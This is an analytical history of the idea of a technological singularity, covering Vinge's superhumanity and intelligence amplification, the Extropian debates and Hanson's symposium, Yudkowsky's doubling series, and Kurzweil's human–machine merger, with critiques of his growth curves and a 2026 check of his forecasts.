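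His two main claims depend on different kinds of superhumanity. The analogy with evolution is about speed, so weak superhumanity would be enough for it. Unknowability needs the strong kind, because people with enough time could in principle work through the reasoning of a fast human-like mind afterwards. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. His case for it rests on comparisons with dogs and other animals, which leave open whether a mind could be as far above humans as humans are above animals.

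The distinction also affects people who hope to become superhuman themselves. In 1998 Vinge discussed uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer. He wrote that the most conservative form of uploading gives only weak superhumanity, because the copy runs faster but does not become much greater in itself. To the outside world, the copy would still count as superhuman.

### The difference from von Neumann

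Vinge said in Locus that he looked for precursors for his 1993 paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and in that context he mentioned the conversation between Ulam and von Neumann. The paper quotes Ulam's sentence and then departs from it. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote. Without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

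Vinge had in mind the biologist Gunther Stent's prediction of a golden age that would also be the end of progress, and he described how it might come about. Hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever wake up. People in such a world could have astonishing technology and greatly changed lives, but there would have been no singularity in Vinge's sense.

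Vinge thought von Neumann had expected a similar result from a different cause. Von Neumann, as Vinge read him, expected progress to become too fast for people to follow, while Vinge expected people to be unable to follow it because something smarter than they are would be responsible. He told Locus that von Neumann's idea was much like his own, but that the fundamental reason was the creation of something "smarter than human". He went further with Orban, saying that progress of the kind von Neumann imagined probably would not happen at all unless someone made or became such a thing. That claim is a forecast about the limits of unaided human research rather than part of a definition, so it could be wrong.

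### Intelligence amplification

A long section of the 1993 paper covers ways to reach superhuman intelligence by enhancing people. Vinge observed that people who talk about creating superhuman beings usually imagine an AI project. He classed work on computer networks and human-computer interfaces as intelligence amplification (IA), and argued that it was as profound as AI, though most of the engineers doing it didn't recognize this. In his view, each improvement in how people find and share information was already a small increase over natural intelligence. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get the maximum score on any existing written intelligence test.

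Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely a much easier road to superhumanity than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. AI researchers would have to work out what human minds are and then build a machine that reproduces them, whereas IA would start from a mind that already works. He also mentioned two conjectures from biology as possible precedents. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an addition to a more primitive form of life based on growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms is a great driving force in evolution.

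The argument is good for the first steps of IA but weaker on how far IA can go, because the brain that gives IA its head start is still limited by its own speed and memory. The test example has a similar limit. People write intelligence tests for people, so a perfect score does not show an ability beyond the human range.

In 1993, a computer science department could have started most of the projects he proposed. Programs for hard search problems could use a human partner's intuition. Artists and computers could work together with the explicit aim of merging their abilities. Some chess tournaments could admit teams of a human and a computer, and he hoped such tournaments would encourage research on IA as computer chess had encouraged research on AI. He also wanted interfaces that people could use away from a desk, and decision-support systems in which the user guides the program as much as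 the program informs the user.

Other projects concerned groups. Vinge suggested that local networks could make a team more effective than its members, if designers thought of the team as a "combination organism" and worked out rules of order for it. He emphasized the Internet most, and thought progress was fastest there. In the NASA version he wrote that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of the same year (Vinge, 1993), doesn't include that remark. He offered Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, as evidence. He thought computer systems would collapse under their own complexity if administrators didn't have help from its "group mind".

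Vinge's most physical proposals involved connecting machines to nerves and brains. He saw artificial limbs that connect to nerves as an exciting step towards direct communication, and thought even a slow link into the brain would help stroke victims. Fast links seemed much harder to him, particularly if they were to add to the brain's existing pathways, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around a link present from the start.

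He had hoped that the discussion would turn up some clearly safer approaches, since IA lets people take part in the change. It did not. "Alas," he wrote, all he was sure of was that people should consider these proposals and that they might provide more options. One worry came from an informal reviewer of the paper, who pointed out that IA for individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". (In the magazine version, Vinge makes the point himself, without mentioning the reviewer.)

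Vinge also argued from evolution that humans carry millions of years of baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly, and that an amplified human would carry it too. He thought a creature built from nothing might be much more benign than one with a core "based on fang and talon". Vinge thus saw human origins, usually taken as a reason to expect human sympathies, as a source of danger. His argument does not show that a newly built mind would be benign, only that it would lack this one known source of danger. By 2008 Vinge was less worried about the elite. He told Orban that people who grew smarter along with their machines would probably be more benign than most past elites, but that he still found the prospect unsettling.

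Near the end of the paper he asked what people should wish for if they could shape the singularity to fit their most extravagant hopes. He answered that humans would become their own successors, so knowledge of their roots would soften whatever injustice occurred. Those who chose to remain unaltered would be treated kindly, and perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Immortality would also be possible.

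This is as close as Vinge came in 1993 to the later idea of people merging with technology, and he was uneasy about it. He thought a mind that never grew would come to resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that grew enough might feel little kinship with the person it had once been. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), he compared a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye poured into a bathtub, then a swimming pool, and finally the Atlantic. He also expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate so fully that parts of a self could be copied and merged. The idea of separate, lasting persons might then stop making sense, even if everything had gone well.

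### The event and the routes to it

In 1998 Vinge reduced his concept to two points. He argued that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring kinds of progress that are qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. He called AI, IA, the Internet and biology "mechanisms", and said the two points left the form of the post-human world entirely open.

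By this standard, a singularity is the creation of a greater-than-human mind, and joining people to machines is one way to create one. An interface that made its users superhumanly intelligent would cause a singularity because of what they could then do. There would be no singularity if everyone had an interface but nobody thought better than the ablest people do now. Advanced technology alone does not qualify either. Vinge agreed, in a reply to Bostrom, that nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) would not lead to a singularity without superintelligence.

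It is less clear whether Vinge's definition requires a runaway. His 1993 paper called superhumanity the "essence" of the singularity in one place and the "intellectual runaway" its essence in another. Superhumanity could occur without a runaway if someone created a greater mind that was unable to design a better one. Vinge's replies of 1998 mostly settle the question. He described very rapid technological development as a plausible side effect of superintelligence, and he counted a slow transition, or "soft takeoff", as one form the singularity could take. So he expected a runaway to follow from the singularity, but his definition does not require one.

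Vinge's definition includes unknowability, but he weakened that claim over the years. In 1995 he told Kelly that things were "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. Three years later the economist Robin Hanson argued that creatures with a human level of understanding could grasp higher levels at least in general terms, perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to find a milder picture more plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He continued to argue that progress would be *less* knowable than before, a much more modest claim than his 1983 image of a stone wall.

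Vinge's singularity always involved a mind greater than a human's, whether people built it or became it. He told Orban in 2008 that the singularity comes down to "making or becoming things that are smarter than humans". But in his answer to Kelly he mentioned only machines. He said that machines as smart as humans would soon be followed by smarter ones, and that this would end the human era. Someone who first learned of the idea from that interview could reasonably have concluded that Vinge's singularity involved only machines.

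## The word among transhumanists, 1989 to 2000

Marc Stiegler's short story "The Gentle Seduction" describes a singularity that a person lives through and grows into. It appeared in the science-fiction magazine *Analog* in April 1989, six years before Kelly's interview. In lines quoted by the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, a character says that Singularity will come when technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". The character credits the idea to Vinge, but the definition leaves out the greater-than-human mind that was central to Vinge's version. It is closer to von Neumann's idea, as Vinge understood it.

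According to Feedbagel's summary, the story's heroine is 25 and works with trees near Mount Rainier, while her friend Jack, almost 33, works with computers. Leveau-Vallier (2016), in *The Gentle Seduction*, lists the inventions that follow: headbands, nanobots (microscopic robots), rejuvenation and immortality. Each one worries her until she tries it, and then "it just didn't seem to matter". Readers discussing the story on frontpage recall that she did not want immortality at first, and that her mind eventually grows enough to communicate with aliens.

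She never reaches Vinge's wall because she changes along with the technology, much as Moravec had said he would. But each step also changes her judgment of the next one, so her contentment at the end is weak evidence that she was wrong to be wary at 25.

Someone who remembered the plot better than the definition could easily conclude that a singularity is the enhancement of people. The publisher's description of Stiegler's collection *The Gentle Seduction* (1990) encourages that reading, because it mentions "the transformation of humanity through nanotechnology" but no superhuman machine.

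### Extropians and Singularitarians

The Extropians were transhumanists who gathered around the philosopher Max More from the late 1980s and argued on an email list. They hoped for longer lives and better minds, so they took forecasts about greater minds to be partly about what they themselves might become.

One of them, Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The word later came to mean an activist, or "friend of the Singularity", who tries to bring the event about. In September 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, described Moravec and Drexler as "Strong Singularitarians". Hanson asked whether they all meant the same thing by "singularity".

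In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky defined a Singularitarian as someone who regards the singularity as a possible, beneficial and non-mystical event and works towards it. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence the same year. His definition allowed for different versions of the event, but Michael Anissimov later argued for limiting the word to people who advocate superintelligence. Kurzweil's 2005 definition doesn't require activism, only that a person understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

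The Extropians' list of frequently asked questions defined the singularity as the time of fastest technological development. This definition doesn't require a greater mind, an enhanced person or infinite growth. If technology follows an S-shaped curve, dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L), where x is the level of technology and L is its ceiling, it grows fastest at x = L/2, halfway to the ceiling, and then slows down. Any growth that speeds up and later levels off has such a moment, so a singularity of this kind is close to guaranteed, but people could be sure of its date only after it had passed.

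In *The Spike* (1997), the Australian novelist and critic Damien Broderick preferred to call the event "the Spike", after the shape of a steepening curve on a graph of progress against time. He expected it around 2050, or perhaps 2030, and a year later he moved the early date to 2020. Broderick took Vinge's "singularity" to mean only a barrier to confident forecasts of technology. But when he described life beyond the Spike, he wrote mostly about people, who would rewrite their DNA, escape death and have centuries to learn the violin or mathematics.

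### Hanson's symposium

By 1998 people were using the word so loosely that the economist Robin Hanson tried to pin down one version of it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept and 13 did. Good, Minsky, Moravec, Drexler and Stent were among those who did not. Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September.

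| Commentator | What he took the claim to be | His response |
|---|---|---|
| Gregory Benford | Part of humanity takes off beyond the others' view | Something always resists, and most people would barely notice |
| David Brin | Human transcendence, this time through technology | Highly likely, since the alternative is "too awful to accept" |
| Damien Broderick | A barrier to confident forecasts | People should start thinking about it now |
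| Nick Bostrom | Up to three claims: near-vertical progress, superintelligence and unpredictability | Doubts unpredictability |
| Alexander Chislenko | A single point where development speeds up infinitely or breaks | No longer expects one |
| Robin Hanson | Smarter minds make still smarter ones ever faster, and humans cannot understand them | Doubts both halves |
| Peter McCluskey | A jolt for people who expect steady change | Useful, but the name encourages apocalyptic thinking |
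| Max More | Superintelligence quickly follows human-level AI and transforms the world within weeks | Expects "a Surge, not a Singularity" |
| Michael Nielsen | AI dominates everything people care about dominating, and prediction fails | The first is questionable, the second too pessimistic |
| Mitchell Porter | A family of scenarios | Sort them by their assumptions |
| Anders Sandberg | Growth so fast that groups of people drift far apart | Trade and learning may limit the gap |
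| Damien Sullivan | Even people at the leading edge cannot follow events | Finds this unsupported |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Runaway positive feedback | Expects it and welcomes it |

Bostrom considered a case in which very fast progress and superintelligence arrived but the future remained fairly predictable. He asked whether people should then say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. He called this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people did not talk past one another.

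Max More thought superintelligence would most likely come from integrating humans and machines better, and he looked forward to becoming superintelligent himself. But he and Nielsen both focused their criticism on AI because they took it to be Vinge's main case.

### The economic objections

Hanson's main economic objection was that faster thinking raises the *level* of output once, rather than its rate of growth. If an economy grows by 3 percent a year and smarter machines suddenly make it 20 percent larger, it gains about six years' growth and then goes back to growing by 3 percent a year. Faster growth would need continual further improvements, so the objection again depends on the size of each step in Good's loop.

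Hanson expected those steps to get harder. Intelligence test scores had risen through the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more capable, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not sped up, because chip design had grown harder too.

Hanson did not rule out explosive growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he modelled an economy that could switch from a slow mode, in which people's reluctance to wait for returns limits investment, to a fast one, in which only the world's wealth limits it. From historical trends, he estimated that the switch might come in about a century and a half, far later than Vinge had predicted.

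More's economic objection was that a superintelligence would need money, the results of experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He pointed out that firms had used computers for decades before gains in productivity became visible.

Vinge repeated his earlier argument about fast simulations and added that the speedup might look vertical compared with the human phase of history. In the posts collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson replied that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become much faster in the twentieth century with little effect on growth. Hal Finney suggested in the same collection that computers might still have too little power to matter. Once they had thousands or millions of times humanity's total brainpower, he thought, problem-solving might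 rise by a similar factor.

Even on that assumption, Hanson said, growth might only double the relevant total every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough to fit Vinge's idea. But an economy growing at that rate, 41 percent a year, would be 32 times larger after a decade, and few people living through it would find "singularity" an unreasonable name.

Vinge never offered a growth model to counter Hanson's. He told More that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. He also offered the sceptics a conjecture, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponential improvement in hardware would then bring only linear progress in software. Vinge did not claim that this was true, but in a ranking of outcomes that Finney and colleagues include, he put a failure to manage software complexity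 second, behind a very fast takeoff. Intelligence amplification came next, tied with a gentle outcome in which humanity and its technology form one large organism.

After reading Vinge's two-point definition, Hanson conceded with "O.K. Uncle." He wrote that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's opinions about dates and speed were no part of the concept. That is a fair complaint about a forecast, since nobody can test a claim that leaves out how fast and how soon, but it matters less for a definition, which only has to identify which event would count.

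Hanson had picked Vinge's version to avoid what he called an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky (1998) replied that Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it, and that his own question was about "Earth's Singularity". Treating the word as the name of a real event that nobody has seen yet makes it easy for its meaning to drift, because people can describe the event in quite different ways and all believe they are discussing the same thing.

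### Yudkowsky's series of doublings

Yudkowsky had already given a much more definite version in a 1996 essay, "Staring into the Singularity". He started from computers that double in speed every two years while humans do the research. Suppose AI systems as capable as humans take over, and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total is

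2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 times the original |
| 2nd | 1 year | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 8 times |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 1,024 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | About 1 million times |
| 30th | 0.12 seconds | About 1 billion times |

This is a true finite-time singularity, and it depends on one strong assumption: every doubling, without end, takes the same two years of work as the machines experience them. Nothing gets harder, and nothing has to wait for the outside world. The growth rate is then proportional to the speed already reached, which gives the square law behind von Foerster's doomsday. (If the machines benefited from each small gain immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling, infinity would arrive after about 2.9 years.)

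Small changes to the assumption have large effects. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much thinking as the last, it takes three-quarters as much calendar time, and the total rises from four years to eight. If each takes twice as much thinking, every doubling lasts two years, so growth is merely exponential and there is no singularity. Hanson identified the same weak point in 1998, writing that such arguments assume the task of self-improvement "stays equally hard".

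Physical limits would stop the series even if the research never got harder. By the tenth doubling, the machines would have to design, manufacture and install their own replacements in a day and a half. The thirtieth would have to happen in less time than light takes to circle the Earth. Any minimum delay would keep the series from reaching infinity, as it would in Good's loop. Limits on signal speed, component size and heat removal would also probably end the doublings. The machines might still become thousands of times faster first, which would be enough to meet Vinge's definition.

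The series describes machines improving machines, and no person in it becomes smarter. By 1998, though, Yudkowsky had again given people a role, in a first stage, lasting up to a generation, that begins when the first "transhuman" starts to complicate history. Only after that would someone build an AI able to enhance itself. He also conceded to Hanson that if the singularity came through neurological enhancement, his description of a self-improving AI would be "totally irrelevant", but he did not say that the event would then need a different name.

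### Enhancement as one of three meanings

Broderick reported in his comment for the symposium that Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, had sorted the existing uses of "singularity" into three groups. In the *Transcension*, people become more than human through augmentation or uploading. The *Inflexion Point* is the moment when progress stops accelerating and starts to slow, as the Extropians' definition describes. The *Wall*, or prediction horizon, is the limit on foresight described in Vinge's column.

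By 1998 transhumanists recognised a sense of "singularity" in which the event was the change in people themselves. Sandberg thought this the most dangerous of the three senses, because it was so overwhelming that it tended to end discussion. It was still broader than a merger with machines, since a person could be augmented by drugs or genes alone.

The other two senses do not require enhancement, and Hanson's commentators mostly argued about AI, speed and predictability. Fiction, apart from Stiegler's story, seems to have had a similar emphasis. Broderick (2012) wrote that for Vinge, Iain M. Banks, Charles Stross and other pioneers, the singularity "usually begins with artificial intelligence". Among transhumanists in the 1990s, enhancement was a familiar route to the singularity and a common hope for what would follow it, but it was only one of the word's several meanings.

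## Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, 1999 to 2024

Ray Kurzweil came to the subject as an inventor of machines that scan print, read it aloud and recognise speech. He told the website Edge that most inventors fail because the market is not ready, not because they can't get something to work. To time his own products, he began charting how fast computers, memory and communications were improving. He developed these charts into a theory of history, which he used between 1999 and 2024 to make merging with machines part of what "singularity" meant.

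### Four definitions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines: When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence* came out in 1999. Its publisher promised a world where "the line between humanity and technology fades", and Kurzweil later described his book as being about an ever closer connection between biological and artificial intelligence. In *Computer Graphics World*, Kurzweil (2000) imagined a time when people without neural implants cannot meaningfully join conversations with people who have them.

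Kurzweil's next long essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), centred on the singularity, which it defined as technological change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Speed was the new element in this definition. Vinge's had required a greater mind, but Kurzweil's mentions neither a greater mind nor a merger. According to the summary in a 2004 reprint, machines surpass human intelligence, this leads to the singularity, and the merger is one of the implications. A February 2001 post to the Extropians' list reproduces the essay under the title "The Singularity is Near: A Book Précis", so Kurzweil already had a longer work in mind.

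In "The Six Epochs", the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) kept speed in the definition, describing a future period of change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Two pages later, he added a new element, saying that the singularity will represent "the culmination of the merger of our biological thinking and existence with our technology". He divided the history of the universe into six epochs (physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger, and the spread of intelligence through the universe) and said that the singularity would begin with the fifth. The book's front flap presents the merger as the essence of the singularity, a word Vinge had used for superhumanity.

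Kurzweil himself was less definite. In a Q&A he published about the book, he described an "intimate merger" of humans and their technology, then asked whether that was the singularity and answered, "No, that's just the precursor." He said the singularity would come when machines were redesigning themselves so quickly that unenhanced humans could not follow. A year later, in *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) gave the two developments equal weight, describing a merger of man and machine "coupled with the sudden explosion in machine intelligence".

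In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), subtitled *When We Merge with AI*, Kurzweil defined the singularity as the merger itself. He predicted that people would extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. "This event is what I mean by the Singularity," he wrote. In 2001 and 2005 he had defined the singularity by the speed of technological change, which became part of his explanation of how the merger will happen.

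### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's argument begins with what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that an evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to create its next stage, so later stages arrive sooner. He counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Computers are his clearest example, because engineers use existing computers to design better ones. As computing becomes cheaper, people also spend more on developing it, so the growth rate itself rises.

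The 2001 essay contains a small mathematical model of this. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW.

This is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then multiplies V in the second equation by spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially at its own rate g. If N starts at 1, the result is

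dW/dt = ab·e^(gt)·W.

The percentage growth rate, ab·e^(gt), now increases exponentially too, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. (The exponent in the essay's printed solution grows only with t², which is slower, but the curve he fitted to real machines is a true double exponential.) He thinks the model is conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But b stays constant, so a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people have already discovered. The model therefore assumes there are none of the diminishing returns that Thorstad describes.

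For his data, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. By his count, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. His formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000, by the formula |
|---|---|
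| 1900 | 0.00001 |
| 1950 | About 1 |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

Kurzweil accepts that even this curve contains no mathematical singularity. He wrote in 2001 and 2005 that the growth would only look like a break to people with today's limited abilities, and in 2024 he called the word a metaphor.

### Brains, 2029 and nanobots

To compare computers with people, Kurzweil estimated that the brain can perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. Under the formula, $1,000 buys that much computing power in about 2023. In 2005 he reduced the estimate to 10¹⁶ and gave 2020 as the date. If computing power doubles every year, an error of a factor of 100 in the estimate moves the date by less than seven years.

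Kurzweil accepts that hardware is not enough. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, since the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen of its several hundred regions. He predicted that they would model the rest by the mid-2020s. By 2029, he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. He first gave the 2029 date in 1999 and has kept to it.

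He also argues that a machine at the human level will necessarily go beyond it. A person who learns French can't copy the skill into someone else's head, but a computer can pass on what it has learned in seconds. It also remembers facts exactly, and its circuits are more than a million times faster than neurons. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, points out that having some advantages does not make a machine better overall. This objection is fair if the machine matches people in only some respects, but it has less force if the machine matches them in everything and also has the extra speed and memory.

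The next step is the merger. In the 2005 version, nanobots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. Billions of them would create virtual reality from inside the nervous system, connect brains over the internet and add to human intelligence. The biological part of a person's mind would stay the same size while the machine part at least doubled each year. If implants began with a thousandth of the brain's capacity and doubled yearly, they would equal the brain after ten years and have a thousand times its capacity after twenty. Kurzweil expected the machine part to predominate in the 2030s.

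By 2024 Kurzweil had come to expect that most of the extra capacity would be outside the skull. He wrote that in the 2030s people would connect the upper ranges of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to the cloud. The machine portions would at first provide thousands of times more capacity than the biological ones, and millions of times more by 2045.

These figures measure computing power, which is a poor guide to how well the combined mind would think. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, as Kurzweil often stresses. If a person's biological brain had to take part in every thought, it would slow the machinery attached to it. If it didn't, most of the thinking would happen in the machine.

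### The arithmetic of 2045

To estimate when the singularity would occur, Kurzweil compared the computing power the world would produce in a year with the capacity of all human brains. Ten billion brains, each performing 10¹⁶ calculations per second, would together perform 10²⁶ per second. He assumed the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
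|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ | 10²⁶ |
| Thousand-dollar purchases per year | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| New computing power per year | 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ | 10³⁵ |
| Capacity of all human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| New computing power divided by human capacity | 1 to 1,000 | 1 billion |

By Kurzweil's estimates, the computers built each year in the early 2030s would match or exceed the computing capacity of the whole human race. He wrote that this would not be the singularity, because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He chose 2045 because he thought a billionfold ratio would. AI Impacts finds this unconvincing, and it is hard to see why adding a second humanity's worth of computing every year, let alone a thousand, would fail to transform society. The billionfold threshold might serve as an upper bound on when something drastic should have happened.

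The number also depends heavily on a round figure for spending. Once $1,000 buys as much computing as all human brains together, a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much. If the world spent a tenth of that amount, it would get only 100 million times as much.

The growth between the two columns is faster than any Kurzweil had reported. For $1,000 to buy a million to a billion times more computing power after about thirteen years, the amount it buys would have to double every five to eight months. Doubling once a year would multiply it by only about 8,000. AI Impacts also notes that he counts the computers made in a year rather than all the computers in use. That makes little difference, because if output doubles every year, including the computers from all previous years would only about double the total.

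In 2024 Kurzweil used "millions" to compare one enhanced person with that person's own biological brain, whereas in 2005 he used "billion" to compare a year's output of computers with all human brains. If ten billion people shared the output of 2045 equally, each would receive the equivalent of a billion brains. The 2024 figure is therefore a few hundred to a thousand times smaller per person, but Kurzweil had not necessarily lowered his forecast, since people might connect only a small part of the world's computers to their brains.

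### Why Kurzweil thinks the result is human

The main argument for regarding this as a merger, and not as the replacement of people by machines, is that humans build the machines, at first on the model of the human brain, and fill them with human knowledge. Kurzweil says that civilisation is already a mixture of people and machines, and that some patients have computerised implants in their brains. If such a patient is still the same person, and each later implant makes only a small difference, it is hard to say which one would turn them into something else. He also defines humanity as the species that tries to extend its physical and mental reach. By that definition, enhancing one's mind is a very human thing to do.

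Kurzweil went further in 2005, writing that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological." The case for the patient depends on continuity, because a particular person persists through each change. A computer that nobody has connected to a brain has no continuity with anyone, and can be human only in the sense that human civilisation produced it. But in that sense the machines in Good's intelligence explosion would be human too, and a "merger" would not require any person to combine with a machine.

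Kurzweil airs doubts about this future in an imagined conversation at the end of the chapter. The speakers are Kurzweil himself (as "Ray"), a woman of 2004 called Molly, a machine intelligence of 2048 called George, and several historical figures. George promises that machines will treat biological people with reverence, and Molly replies that she will be his "revered pet". When Ray compares preserving biological humans to preserving the rainforest, she says this is just what she was afraid of. In his own voice, Kurzweil predicts that looking after unenhanced people will take only a trivial part of the new intelligence.

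### Kurzweil and Vinge

Kurzweil's account always included machine superintelligence. He opened a section of the 2005 chapter with long quotations from Vinge and Good, and his list of principles includes machines that improve their own designs in a cycle too fast for unaided people to follow. His argument depends on these machines. Critics said that progress could not keep accelerating because humans would be unable to keep up, and he answered that the shift to nonbiological intelligence would allow the trend to continue. In 2001 he wrote that progress "will literally get out of our control". In his 2024 account, superhuman AI still comes first and helps people engineer the brain-computer interfaces (devices that pass signals directly between a brain and a computer) that they use to merge with machines.

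Kurzweil therefore widened Vinge's idea. He took human-computer interfaces, one of the four ways Vinge thought a greater-than-human mind could arise, and made the merger of humans and machines the outcome, with AI as the means of reaching it.

| | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone creates or becomes a mind greater than a human's | Many exponential trends converge, machines redesign themselves, and people join with them |
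| Date | Between 2005 and 2030 | 2045 |
| Predictability | Little is knowable beyond the event, a claim he later softened | The overall trends are predictable, and people can say meaningful things about life afterwards |
| Fate of humans | The human era ends, though people might become their own successors | Civilisation remains human, though most of its intelligence is no longer biological |

The two definitions can put the singularity at different dates in the same future. Kurzweil expects a machine able to pass the Turing test in 2029 to already be far better than the best humans in most fields. That would come close to satisfying Vinge's definition about fifteen years before what Kurzweil calls the singularity.

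Kurzweil's position on predictability resembles Moravec's. He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, and points out that physicists have learned about the inside of black holes without going there. He admits he found it hard to see past the horizon when he wrote his first book in the 1980s. His view by 2024 was that people would enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as the change happened, so the future would be incomprehensible only to people as they are now.

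### Objections to the curves

Critics often say that exponential growth runs out of resources, as when rabbits introduced to Australia multiply exponentially for a while, then run short of food and space. Kurzweil agrees that growth in any single technology levels off in an S-shaped curve, but replies that a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limit. Computing has passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. His reply is a good one for twentieth-century computing, but four successful transitions don't guarantee a fifth, and many technologies have no comparable record.

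Kurzweil concedes that matter and energy set a final limit on computing, but in 2001 he said that his models would not approach it in this century. His formula suggests that they would. In 2005 he accepted the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. According to the formula, $1,000 would buy that speed by about 2090 and more than 10⁵⁸ operations per second by 2100. Under Lloyd's limit, a computer that fast would weigh many tonnes, so unless $1,000 could buy one, growth must fall below the formula's predictions before the century ends.

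In *Appendix L*, a supplement to his book, Bess argues that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. He cites Kurzweil's claim that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress, at the rate of the year 2000, in fourteen years, and then another twenty years' worth in seven. If the time kept halving, the series 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … would come to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil's model doesn't imply that the time keeps halving. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive blocks of "twenty years' progress" take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the total never converges. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how to measure a year's worth of progress in general, so it is difficult to check whether the twenty-first century is on course for the 20,000 years' worth that Kurzweil predicts.

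Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration in general is a chart of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both scales logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. An obvious objection is that he chose the events himself, so he added fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped these events into 28 milestones, with a similar result.

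Adding more lists cannot remove a bias that all of their compilers share. People know much more about the recent past and divide it more finely, so the listed events crowd towards the present. The chart's design adds to this crowding because the gap after an event can never be longer than the time since the event. A straight line on the chart means that each gap is a fixed fraction of the time remaining until today. If that pattern continued, infinitely many milestones would have to occur before today, and a similar chart drawn in 1900 would have put the singularity in 1900.

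Other critics object to calling the trend a law. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) criticises Kurzweil for treating an exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. Randy Isaac, who was head of basic science at IBM, had suggested that Moore's law might just be a set of expectations and goals within the industry. Kurzweil answers that computing improved at an exponential pace long before anyone had heard of Moore's law. He compares technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable even though the path of each molecule is not. The comparison explains how a smooth trend can come from chaotic events, but it doesn't show that the trend will last. Gas molecules will obey the same laws next year, while engineers may face harder problems or investors may lose interest.

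### The forecasts in 2026

Kurzweil's habit of giving dates makes him easier to test than most writers on the singularity.

| Forecast | Made in | Due | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2005 | About 2010 | Nearly right: Japan's K computer reached this speed in 2011 |
| The same power for $1,000 | 2005 | 2020 | Missed |
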